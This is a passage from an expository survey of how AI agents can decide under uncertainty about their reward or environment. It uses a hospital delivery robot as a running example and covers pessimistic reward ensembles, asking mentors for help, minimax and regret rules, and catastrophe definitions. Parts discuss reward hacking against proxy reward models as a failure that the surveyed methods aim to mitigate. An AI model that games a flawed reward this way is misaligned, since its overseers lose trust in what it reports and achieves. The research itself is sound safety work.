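| Both | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

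On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer answers before its accuracy fell. The penalty, trained only on GSM8K questions, also helped on the other two tests, where the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer. That is a good rule when the reward model is this unreliable, but it would also reject an unusual answer that was better than the rest.

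Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build distance into the candidate set. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the written one on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the system before training. They then plan for the worst reward with that correlation. All the candidates have the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which fixes both the zero and the units. Measured in standard deviations, the new policy's true improvement over the reference is at least

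r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²)

Here m is the improvement in the written reward, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference. With r = 0.8 and m = 1, the guarantee is 0.2 if D is 2, but −0.4 if D is 5. The same gain in written reward can therefore guarantee an improvement or allow a loss, depending on how far the policy moved. In five test environments, the method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalised distance from the reference but relied on a single written reward.

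Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies that stay where the reference policy sometimes goes. Elsewhere the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the worst case is unbounded. If the reference robot never entered the sterile corridor, the guarantee does not cover a policy that enters it.

A single penalty for the whole policy can also be too conservative while only partly preventing reward hacking, as in a small test in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In that test, reducing the influence of individual answers with fragile scores gave a higher true reward. Pessimism in the reward model may also replace the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on a pessimistic reward did better without that penalty than with it.

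Some methods with similar names address a different uncertainty, which is how users will differ from the people in the training data. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) makes it robust to users whose preferences differ from those in the data. *TPO* (2026) handles simultaneous changes in the mix of user groups, their prompts and their preferences. These methods protect people whom the data underrepresent, but if all the groups share a mistaken preference for lists, training will still reward lists.

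### How far a minimum protects

If, for every answer, at least one reward model does not overrate it, the minimum of the models' scores never exceeds the true reward. A policy's true reward is then at least as high as its score, however hard the developers optimise. This can be a different model for each answer, so every model may be badly wrong on some answers. The condition makes sense only if the scores share a zero and units. Even when it holds, the minimum can still reject good answers that one model underrates.

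A long search makes the condition hard to meet. Suppose each of five models overrates a bad answer with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same bad answer with probability 0.00032, so a search that turns up 12,500 bad answers would include about four that all five overrate. If the models also share a flaw that makes them overrate 1% of bad answers, there would be about 125 more, and adding models with the same flaw would not remove them.

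Inverse reward design avoids lava because its prior includes rewards that penalise lava, even though no training data support them. An ensemble has no such prior, so its members differ on lava only if their random seeds happen to make them, and they may not, as with Young's eight networks. If every reward model scores the end of the level above the coin, the minimum across the models will too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

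## Gathering information and asking for help during deployment

An agent can resolve uncertainty that remains after training by asking its designer a question, or by testing a floor before speeding up. To do this, it needs a policy that depends on what it has learned since deployment. Its designers have to evaluate that whole policy across the candidate environments.

### One hidden environment

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) introduced the model that Bordais and Raskin use, in which the agent sees its state but not which of a finite list of environments it is in. The paper gives the example of medical treatment guidelines that must work for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart by diagnosis. The guidelines can depend on how a patient responds to the first doses. A robust planner that lets the probabilities change at every step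 ignores this information.

Good policies in this model can be complicated. The best policy may have to randomise, as in the example of the two doors, one of them locked. In another example, the agent observes random outcomes until a random event stops it, then bets on the environment that makes the whole record more probable. The record can be arbitrarily long, and no policy with finite memory does as well in both environments.

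*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two card games to show how certain an agent can become. In the first, a deck of 52 cards is missing one. The player can draw a random card and put it back as many times as she likes before naming the missing card. If she waits until she has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, she wins with probability one. In the second game, the deck has an extra copy of one card, and the player can draw many times and then name the card she has seen most often. More draws bring her chance of winning as close to one as she likes, but never to one, because she could always happen to draw a wrong card most often.

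### Where the average and the worst case agree

Bordais and Raskin compare the worst-case rule with averaging in this model. They consider objectives that each run either meets or fails, such as reaching a target or never hitting anyone. If the prior gives every environment nonzero probability, a policy succeeds with probability one on average exactly when it succeeds with probability one in every environment. The same equivalence holds for success with probability arbitrarily close to one.

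The reason is the same as for the regret bound under domain randomisation. A policy's failure rate in environment e is at most its average failure rate divided by p(e). World C has probability 0.02, so if the hospital robot fails in 0.02% of runs on average, it fails in at most 0.0002 / 0.02 = 1% of runs in world C. Reducing the average failure rate towards zero therefore reduces the failure rate in every environment towards zero. At an ordinary failure rate the two rules can still disagree, since a robot that fails in 1% of runs on average could fail in half its runs in world C.

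A game with their three-card deck shows both situations. The player can draw a card, return it, and draw again before guessing whether card 1 or card 2 is the double. As before, she starts out three-quarters sure that it is card 2. If she draws a card 2, Bayes' rule gives

(3/4 × 2/3) / (3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3) = 6/7

If she draws a card 1 instead, it drops to 3/5. Each card 2 she draws doubles the odds that card 2 is the double, and each card 1 halves them.

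With unlimited draws, she could wait until one card is seven draws ahead and then name it. She would be right with probability 128/129, or 99.2%, whichever card is the double, and would need about 21 draws on average. Waiting for a bigger lead would bring her closer to certainty, so the same approach satisfies both rules.

Now suppose she must guess after a single draw. Naming the card she drew wins two-thirds of the time in both environments, and no policy guarantees a higher chance in both. But even after drawing a card 1, she still thinks card 2 is more likely to be the double, so the policy with the best average is to name card 2 whatever she draws. That policy wins three-quarters of the time on average, but it never wins if card 1 is the double.

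The game also illustrates Bordais and Raskin's theorem that the best guaranteed value equals the best average under the most pessimistic prior. If b is the probability that card 2 is the double, the best average after one draw is the largest of 2/3, b and 1 − b. This is lowest, at 2/3, for any b between 1/3 and 2/3. Statisticians call a prior that gives the lowest value least favourable. A policy with the best average under such a prior doesn't always have the best guarantee. At b = 2/3, for example, always naming card 2 also wins two-thirds of the time on average, but it never wins if card 2 is not the double.

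The proof treats the problem as a game in which the designers choose a probability distribution over policies and an adversary chooses the prior. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, with finitely many environments, neither side gains by choosing second. Bordais and Raskin also show that a single policy that randomises as it acts can reproduce any mixture of policies, so the designers don't need to draw a policy at random beforehand.

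They compute these values using the fact that moving a small amount of probability between environments changes the best average success rate by at most that amount. Ignoring a candidate with probability 0.001 therefore changes that rate by at most 0.001. Their algorithm tracks the agent's beliefs through the possible observations, drops a candidate when its probability is close to zero, and continues with the shorter list. They prove that after enough informative observations, at least one candidate's probability will very likely have fallen close enough to zero to be dropped. An observation is informative only if it comes from a state and action whose outcomes have different probabilities in different environments, so the hospital robot gets no informative observations from driving on level floors. For the worst-case value, the algorithm repeats the calculation on a fine grid of priors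 and takes the lowest result.

These problems are hard but solvable. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether nearly certain success is possible using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, although the time may grow much faster. For a fixed number of environments, the time is also polynomial. Their method for approximating the worst-case value needs doubly exponential memory. Bordais and Raskin reduce this to exponential, or to polynomial when the transition probabilities are fractions with small denominators. Even with two environments, no algorithm can always approximate these values in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If the hidden part of the state can change during a run, as it can in a general partially observable process, no algorithm solves every case.

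### What a test is worth

Those results concern the chance of success. The hospital robot's designers care about returns, and whether information is worth having can then depend on the decision rule. If the inspection that reveals the robot's world before it picks a policy takes 4 points off the return, it is still the better choice under averaging and minimax regret, but the dock remains better under the worst-case rule.

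The highest price that each rule would accept shows how far apart they are:

| Rule | Best score without the test | Score with a free test | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 90.8 | 95.6 | 4.8 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| CVaR, q = 0.10 | 52 | 56 | 4 |
| Quantile, q = 0.10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.10, the quantile rule depends only on world A, where Fast is the best policy, so the test cannot raise the score. Minimax regret would favor the test even if running it took 19 off the score. If the designers' probabilities are right, the robot would then average 76.6, 14.2 less than with Fast.

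Under the worst-case rule, the robot skips the test because nothing it could learn would improve its return in world C. It would take the test if the information helped in the worst world. Suppose the robot can also take the detour by the service lift, which returns −20, 0 and 90 in worlds A, B and C. Without the test, the best of the four policies guarantees 0, or about 32 if the robot chooses between policies at random. With the test, the robot can use Fast in world A, Careful in B and the detour in C, which guarantees 66 after subtracting 4 for the test.

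All of this assumes that the test itself is safe, but the robot may have no way to find out whether a ramp is slippery except by driving onto it.

### When trying an action is the danger

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. As with the one-way routes in Chen and colleagues' example, no algorithm can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. Most theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, or that someone resets it regularly. Other work gives the agent enough knowledge in advance to stay safe, such as the exact safety limits.

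Exploration makes this worse. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents whose behaviour eventually becomes optimal in every environment of a very broad class, which requires them to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, for every conceivable event, including its own destruction, such an agent eventually either causes it or loses the ability to. An agent can pass this optimality test after ruining its prospects, because the test compares it only with the best it could still do. As Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent that has entered Hell counts as optimal from then on, since every action there is equally bad.

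An agent can avoid the problem if somebody else knows which actions are safe. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that acts in environments with traps and occasionally hands a decision to an advisor. The advisor must avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one, but it doesn't have to be optimal. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, so with enough time the agent could ask about every state. A robot in a real hospital couldn't do that, because it rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

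### How many questions the agent needs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows for infinitely many situations. It measures an agent by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. The agent never observes these chances. Its only feedback is what its mentor would do, which it learns only by asking.

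Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a posterior over world-models to decide when to defer to its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell rely on similarity instead. They assume that advice given in one situation x′ is nearly as good in a similar situation x:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here m is the mentor's policy, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and L limits how quickly advice becomes less reliable as the situation differs more from the one it was given for. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

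Similarity alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a mentor who never would. The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and situations are numbers between 0 and 1. A wrong action then carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. An agent that asks a few hundred questions has to guess in nearly all the sections and is wrong in about half of them. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 100,000.

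The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. In the 2025 version of the method, each step works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following, and uses the weights to choose a provisional action.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
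3. If even that situation is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the provisional action. It also asks at random from time to time, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

The weights keep the number of wrong actions small, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds to L times the threshold. The 2024 paper proves that the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

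Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible changes and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that takes the road to Hell is charged for every step it spends there. Over T steps, both this shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

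T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent with one dimension would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps. With ten dimensions it would ask about 534,000, or more than one every two steps, and the rate would not fall to one in ten until 10²² steps. The agent learns only from its questions, so it has to cover the whole space of situations with them. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of recorded data to start from would reduce the number considerably.

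Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor would drive onto a polished ramp, the agent may too. They also require the agent to measure perfectly how far a situation is from those it has asked about, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. If the robot's sensors don't register polish, a polished ramp looks the same as a dry one that the mentor has already approved. The measured distance is zero, so the robot drives on without asking. The theorem doesn't bound the resulting harm, because the mentor's advice was about a situation further from the current one than the robot can tell.

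### Agents that ask too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well an ordinary agent notices novelty. They put a CoinRun agent with the usual training into 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At any step, the agent could ask an expert for the next action. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins.

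In five of their methods, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure what to do, for example when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. With all five, it got the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin, which was where the environment differed from training.

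Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a network trained to recognise observations unlike those seen in training. It was barely better than the five confidence-based methods when applied to the raw pictures, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the picture, but the moments when it asked for help had no apparent connection to the coin. Asking at random moments clearly beat all five confidence-based methods and did about as well as the detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has missed the coin.

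To find out what a good method could achieve, the researchers trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to use the expert's action. Both did better than the expert playing alone. The system that received the raw image used the expert's action on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system that received only the original agent's internal representation used it on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, having learned to do so near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent probably didn't represent the coin at all, which fits what Langosco and colleagues found in their agent's critic. If the network doesn't represent the coin, a method that depends on the network's uncertainty will not detect that the coin has moved.

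The result also holds outside CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. At each step, the agent had to decide whether to act or give control to an expert it had never worked with in training. Using the expert's time lowered the score. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

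A system trained in the test environments with the expert present usually did far better, so the tasks did leave room for good questions. Danesh and colleagues traced most of the gap to the narrow range of rules that the methods considered, such as asking whenever a single confidence score falls below a threshold. Using rules learned in the test environments instead improved results substantially in 10 of the 19. Better information for choosing among the existing rules usually made little difference. Their experts were programs with a fixed penalty for using them, whereas a hospital's staff would get tired, make mistakes and be busier on some nights than others.

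### Nobody to ask

Sometimes no mentor is available, or the agent must decide before one can answer. Liaw and Plaut study an agent whose only safe option is to abstain. At each step, it can abstain for a reward of 0 or follow a policy it learned earlier, for a reward of at most 1 but a possible loss of any size. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from them. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted.

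An agent that always acts on its first input can have infinite expected regret if extremely unusual situations are common enough that the average distance from familiar situations is infinite. Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where evidence shows acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more steps ahead of it. If situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero, although in high dimensions this takes an impractically long time.

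This approach needs some situations near the familiar ones. Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all 1,000 units away from anything it knows. Acting always earns 1 in one candidate environment and loses 999 each time in another. An agent that acts even once has regret of at least 999 in the second environment, while an agent that never acts has regret of 1,000 in the first. The same trade-off remains for longer runs with more distant situations, so no algorithm can make the average regret per step approach zero in both environments.

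## What caution costs and when it is justified

An agent that holds back when it is unsure gives up whatever it would have earned by acting. Sometimes the loss is small. Bertsimas and Sim's load planner gave up 1.54% of the load's value for strong protection against overloading. The hospital robot gives up more. If its designers' probabilities are right, Careful averages 13.6 points less than Fast, and staying in the dock averages 90.8 less. Whether either is worth the lost points depends largely on the 0.02 probability of world C, which nobody has measured. Economists and statisticians have argued since the 1940s about how to choose when such a probability is missing or doubtful.

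### The break-even probability

Suppose world B keeps its probability of 0.08, world C has probability c, and world A has the rest. The average returns are then

Fast: 100 × (0.92 − c) + 60 × 0.08 − 200c = 96.8 − 300c

Careful: 80 × (0.92 − c) + 70 × 0.08 − 20c = 79.2 − 100c

They are equal when 200c = 17.6, so c = 0.088. Under averaging, the best choice is therefore Fast when the probability of world C is below 8.8%, Careful when it is between 8.8% and 79.2%, and keeping the robot in its dock when it is higher.

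The break-even probability depends on the size of the loss. If Fast loses L points in world C, the two policies have equal averages at c = 17.6 / L. This threshold is 8.8% for the original loss of 200 points, 0.88% for 2,000 points, and about one in 57,000 for a million points. Averaging can therefore be very cautious about a large enough disaster, but the designers have to know whether c is above or below the threshold. With a 200-point loss, designers who are confident that c lies between 1% and 5% can choose Fast without knowing c more precisely. If c could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, averaging doesn't determine which policy to choose, and more driving on level floors won't narrow the range.

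Halpern and Leung give an example in which the choice is even more sensitive. A delivery robot has fallen down the stairs and broken either one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot gains 10,000 points if it continues with one broken cupcake and loses 10,000 if it continues with ten. It gains nothing by going back for a new batch, and loses 4,999 points if it opens the box to check. If both cases are equally likely, checking has the highest expected score, by one point. If the probability of one broken cupcake is 51%, continuing is best, and if it is 49%, going back is best. Halpern and Leung argue that having no idea which case holds is different from believing that both are equally likely.

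However, a mistake near the threshold matters little, and the serious risk is a guess that is far off. Fast averages 0.4 points less than Careful at c = 0.09 and 22.4 points less at c = 0.20.

### Wald's rule and Harsanyi's objection

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the worst-case rule for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Abraham Wald extended it to statistics, and in 1950 he called it generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. Unlike those games, a statistical problem has no opponent with a reason to pick the most harmful outcome, so the rule can protect against cases that nobody has reason to expect.

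Wald's book includes an example of estimating an unknown proportion. Suppose a robot crosses a ramp 100 times to find out how often it slips. The usual estimate is the share of crossings with a slip. Its typical (root mean square) error is largest, at 5 percentage points, when the true rate is 50%. The minimax estimate moves every result towards 50%, and its typical error is 4.5 points whatever the true rate, so it improves the worst case by half a point. But if the true rate is 1%, the typical error is only 1 point for the usual estimate and still 4.5 points for the minimax estimate.

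The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to the worst-case rule in a critique of John Rawls, who had proposed it as a basis for principles of justice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) describes a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death. The rule therefore selects the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street.

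Harsanyi argues that the worst-case rule violates a requirement of continuity, because a remote possibility determines the choice no matter how small its probability becomes. An averaging rule gives that possibility less weight as its probability falls. If the Chicago job is worth 50 points more and death subtracts a million points, taking the flight is the better choice under averaging when the risk is below about one in 20,000.

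He concedes that the worst-case rule sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where its choice does about as well on average as the averaging rule's choice. Leaving the robot in its dock fails that test badly, because it averages 0 and the averaging rule's choice averages 90.8. Careful comes much closer, with an average of 77.2.

Rawls had anticipated arguments from counterexamples. He wrote that they may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, and that the important question is how often and how far it is wrong. Harsanyi answered that rival theories can be compared only on cases where they disagree, and that an error in a theory's most basic principle is not a minor one.

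A better reply is that Harsanyi's traveller can assign a low probability to a crash because millions of flights have landed safely, while the hospital's designers have no such record for ramps. His argument shows that it is irrational to ignore a probability one has good grounds for, but it is weaker against someone who has no such grounds.

Puppe and Schlag (2006) answer a related complaint, that the worst-case rule concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. The mathematician John Milnor showed in 1954 that a short list of axioms leads to the worst-case rule. Puppe and Schlag find that this still holds when the possible payoffs differ between states, as long as they overlap. If one state's payoffs are always lower than those in all the others, a person can ignore that state without breaking the axioms. The designers could therefore ignore a power cut that takes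 300 points from every policy. They could not ignore world C for this reason, because staying in the dock returns 0 there, as it does in the other worlds.

### A worst case over probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain postulates chooses as if maximising average utility under a single prior. He meant the postulates as standards that a reasonable person would accept on reflection. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described situations in which many reasonable people don't wish to follow the postulates.

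In one thought experiment, a person can bet $100 on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single prior explains this. To prefer urn A for both colours, they would have to think black and red were each less than 50% likely in urn B, and the two probabilities would then add up to less than 100%.

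Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in 1989, explain these preferences with a set of priors. The person scores each option by its lowest average utility over the set:

score of an option = min over P in the set of (average utility under P)

Suppose someone thinks that black balls make up between 40% and 60% of urn B and values money in proportion to its amount. A bet on either colour from urn B is then worth $40, and a bet on urn A is worth $50.

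They defend the rule by proving that a person's preferences satisfy several conditions exactly when some set of priors reproduces the person's choices in this way. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are distinctive. The first is aversion to uncertainty: if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, flipping a coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50. The second is that a preference between two options must stay the same when both are mixed with the same guaranteed outcome.

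Savage's approach requires a preference to survive mixing with any option, guaranteed or not. Ranking options by their worst case over priors violates this requirement. Suppose the person chooses $45 for certain over a bet on black from urn B, worth $40. Now suppose a coin flip will decide whether the person keeps their choice or gets a bet on red from urn B instead. Choosing black is now worth $50, because the two bets balance each other, while choosing the money is worth $42.50, so the preference reverses. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider this reasonable, since Savage's stricter condition ignores hedging.

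This rule partly answers Harsanyi, because it gives a danger no more weight than the highest probability that any prior in the set assigns to it. If the robot's designers think that c lies between 0.01 and 0.05, the lowest averages are 81.8 for Fast and 74.2 for Careful, so they choose Fast. If c could be as high as 0.10, the lowest averages are 66.8 for Fast and 69.2 for Careful, so they choose Careful. If the set contains every possible prior, one of them puts all the probability on world C, and the rule becomes Wald's.

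The theorem doesn't determine how wide the set should be. In this example only the upper limit on c matters, and the choice switches when that limit passes 8.8%. The designers need to defend a limit instead of an exact number, which is easier, but they still have to judge ramps without data.

### Regret and options that nobody takes

Savage also proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to Wald's rule. An option the robot never takes can make minimax regret more cautious, as the detour by the service lift did, or less cautious.

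Suppose a supplier offers the robot a racing motor. Using it returns 300 in world A, 0 in world B and −1,000 in world C.

| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Careful | 220 | 0 | 20 | 220 |
| Idle | 300 | 70 | 0 | 300 |
| Racing motor | 0 | 70 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the motor, the largest regrets were 200 for Fast and 20 for Careful, so the rule selected Careful. Adding the motor makes the rule select Fast, even though the robot then doesn't use the motor. The motor improves the best achievable result in world A, so Careful's regret there is now much larger. If the robot can choose at random, it can reduce its maximum regret to about 183, the lowest possible, by driving carefully with probability 5/6 and using the motor with probability 1/6.

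An unlikely opportunity can determine the choice under minimax regret, just as an unlikely danger can under the worst-case rule. Suppose the designers add a one-in-a-billion world where Fast earns 1,000 and Careful earns 80. Careful's largest regret becomes 920, and minimax regret selects Fast.

Not every new option has this effect. Halpern and Leung show that adding an option that isn't strictly the best in any state leaves the choice unchanged. They also show that averaging has two properties the other rules only partly share. Its preferences are unaffected by options the agent doesn't choose, and mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one it prefers. The worst case over priors has only the first property. Minimax regret has only the second, provided that every option on the menu is mixed in the same way. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*,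 uses dependence on the menu to identify ambiguity from a person's behaviour. On this view, the dependence is a sign of doubt about the probabilities and not merely a defect.

Halpern and Leung's rule reduces the influence of unlikely hypotheses. It gives each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies the expected regret by that weight, and minimises the largest result. Suppose the cupcake robot starts with a weight of 1 on both hypotheses. The largest regret is then 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for either alternative, so the robot checks. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This report is about 0.39 times as likely if ten cupcakes are broken as if one is, so the weight on the ten-broken hypothesis drops to 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing falls to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues.

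Like the posterior probabilities of worlds A, B and C, however, their weights would never change on level floors.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

A person with a set of priors may make a plan and then no longer want to follow it after learning something new, unlike a person who updates a single prior by Bayes' rule. The usual way to update a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately, and this can reverse a preference even when nothing unexpected has happened.

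The urn from earlier holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is green. If it is, the player wins. If it isn't, the player bets on red or blue.

Before the announcement, a player who plans to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. A player who plans to bet on red wins if the ball is red or green, which could have a probability as low as 1/3. A player who compares the worst cases over priors therefore plans to bet on blue. But if the player then learns that the ball isn't green, the probability of red is at least 1/3 while the probability of blue could be zero, so the player switches to red. A player who always switches this way wins only if the ball is red or green, so the guaranteed probability of winning is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

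Minimax regret has a similar problem for a different reason. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a student with an exam in two days that may be hard or easy. In one version that fits their conditions, the options have these values:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 12 | 0 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 |
| Play on both days | 3 | 9 |

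On the first day, the largest regret is 7 for playing and then studying, and 9 for either studying or playing on both days, so the student plays and intends to study the next day. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student drops that option from the comparison, the largest regret is 4 for studying and 2 for playing, so the student plays again. If the student keeps it, the regrets are still 7 and 9, and the student studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost options prevents such reversals when the student learns nothing new. Keeping them isn't always enough when the student also receives information.

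Economists have proposed several repairs, the first of which is to require a rectangular set of priors, like the sets that robust planners use. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved that this prevents reversals when plans are judged by their worst case over the priors. In the urn, however, the rectangular set includes a prior under which the ball is certain to be red. Betting on blue then has no guaranteed chance of winning, so the player plans to bet on red from the start. The plan is now consistent, but in the real urn it still guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning.

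Another fix makes the update depend on the original plan. After hearing that the ball isn't green, the player would keep only the priors that still support the bet on blue. A third approach, called consistent planning, accepts that preferences will change and makes the agent plan around its future choices. The player would foresee switching to red and might pay someone to enforce the bet on blue.

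Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, changes what the agent remembers. For every prior in the set, the agent keeps the probability that the prior gave to the observation, along with the return it expected in the cases that the observation ruled out. It then scores a choice by

min over P of [ P(observation) × (average return after it) + (return expected in the cases ruled out) ]

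Let b be the unknown probability of blue, between 0 and 2/3. Green then has probability 2/3 − b, and a win on green counts in both scores. After the player learns that the ball isn't green, betting on blue scores b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every prior. Betting on red scores 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which could be as low as 1/3. The player therefore keeps to the original plan, which guarantees 2/3.

The objection is that the player now gives weight to drawing a green ball, even though that outcome has been ruled out. Many decision theorists hold that only outcomes that are still possible should matter. The agent also has to know what it would have done and earned in every case that didn't happen. That is easy in the urn example but hard in a setting like a hospital. A designer who uses a set of priors has to have the agent keep track of these cases, use a wider set with weaker guarantees, or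 accept that the agent may abandon its plans.

### What counts as a bad result

All of these arguments use the returns as given, but a return is good or bad only in comparison with something else. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and that of the best policy available. Careful has a regret of 20 both in world A, where it returns 80, and in world C, where it returns −20, even though the hospital is better off than with the robot in its dock in world A and worse off in world C.

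Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replace this comparison with two other reference values. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, though a robot that merely knocks over a vase would also qualify. The second reference value therefore marks how bad a catastrophe is. The orthogonal value is the expected return of a course of events that has no connection with what people want. Formally, it is the course of events with the simplest probability distribution, as measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it, among those independent of the true reward. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

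V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

At η = 0, the agent does no better than if it had never been deployed, and at η = 1, it has destroyed all the value the world had beyond that of an arbitrary arrangement of its parts.

The worked example is a 48 by 48 grid with one desirable place and one undesirable place. People have already moved the world close to the desirable place and will keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from future improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that froze the world would score 4.1, so it would be about 0.47-catastrophic without destroying anything.

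Marklund and colleagues also explain why they don't measure catastrophe against the worst possible outcome. They imagine a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city and is terrified of spiders. For this player, the worst outcome is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. An agent with an unrelated goal is much more likely to leave a heap of random blocks, which would still be a catastrophe for the player. Only an agent trying to do harm would build the spiders. Their argument that simple distributions produce such heaps is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language.

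Designers still need a decision rule alongside the definition, because V is itself an average over their uncertainty. Suppose the hospital's baseline is 0, its orthogonal value is −10,000, and an accident in world C loses 6,000 points. Fast is then 0.6-catastrophic in world C, but averaged over all three worlds it returns −25.2 and is only about 0.0025-catastrophic. Designers who care about the rare case would have to apply the definition to each candidate environment separately, then choose how to combine the results.

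### When doing nothing is safe

The baseline also differs from what happens when a deployed agent stops working. A robot that stays in its dock does no harm if the hospital still employs porters, but patients suffer if the hospital no longer employs them and relies on the robot to deliver blood and medicines.

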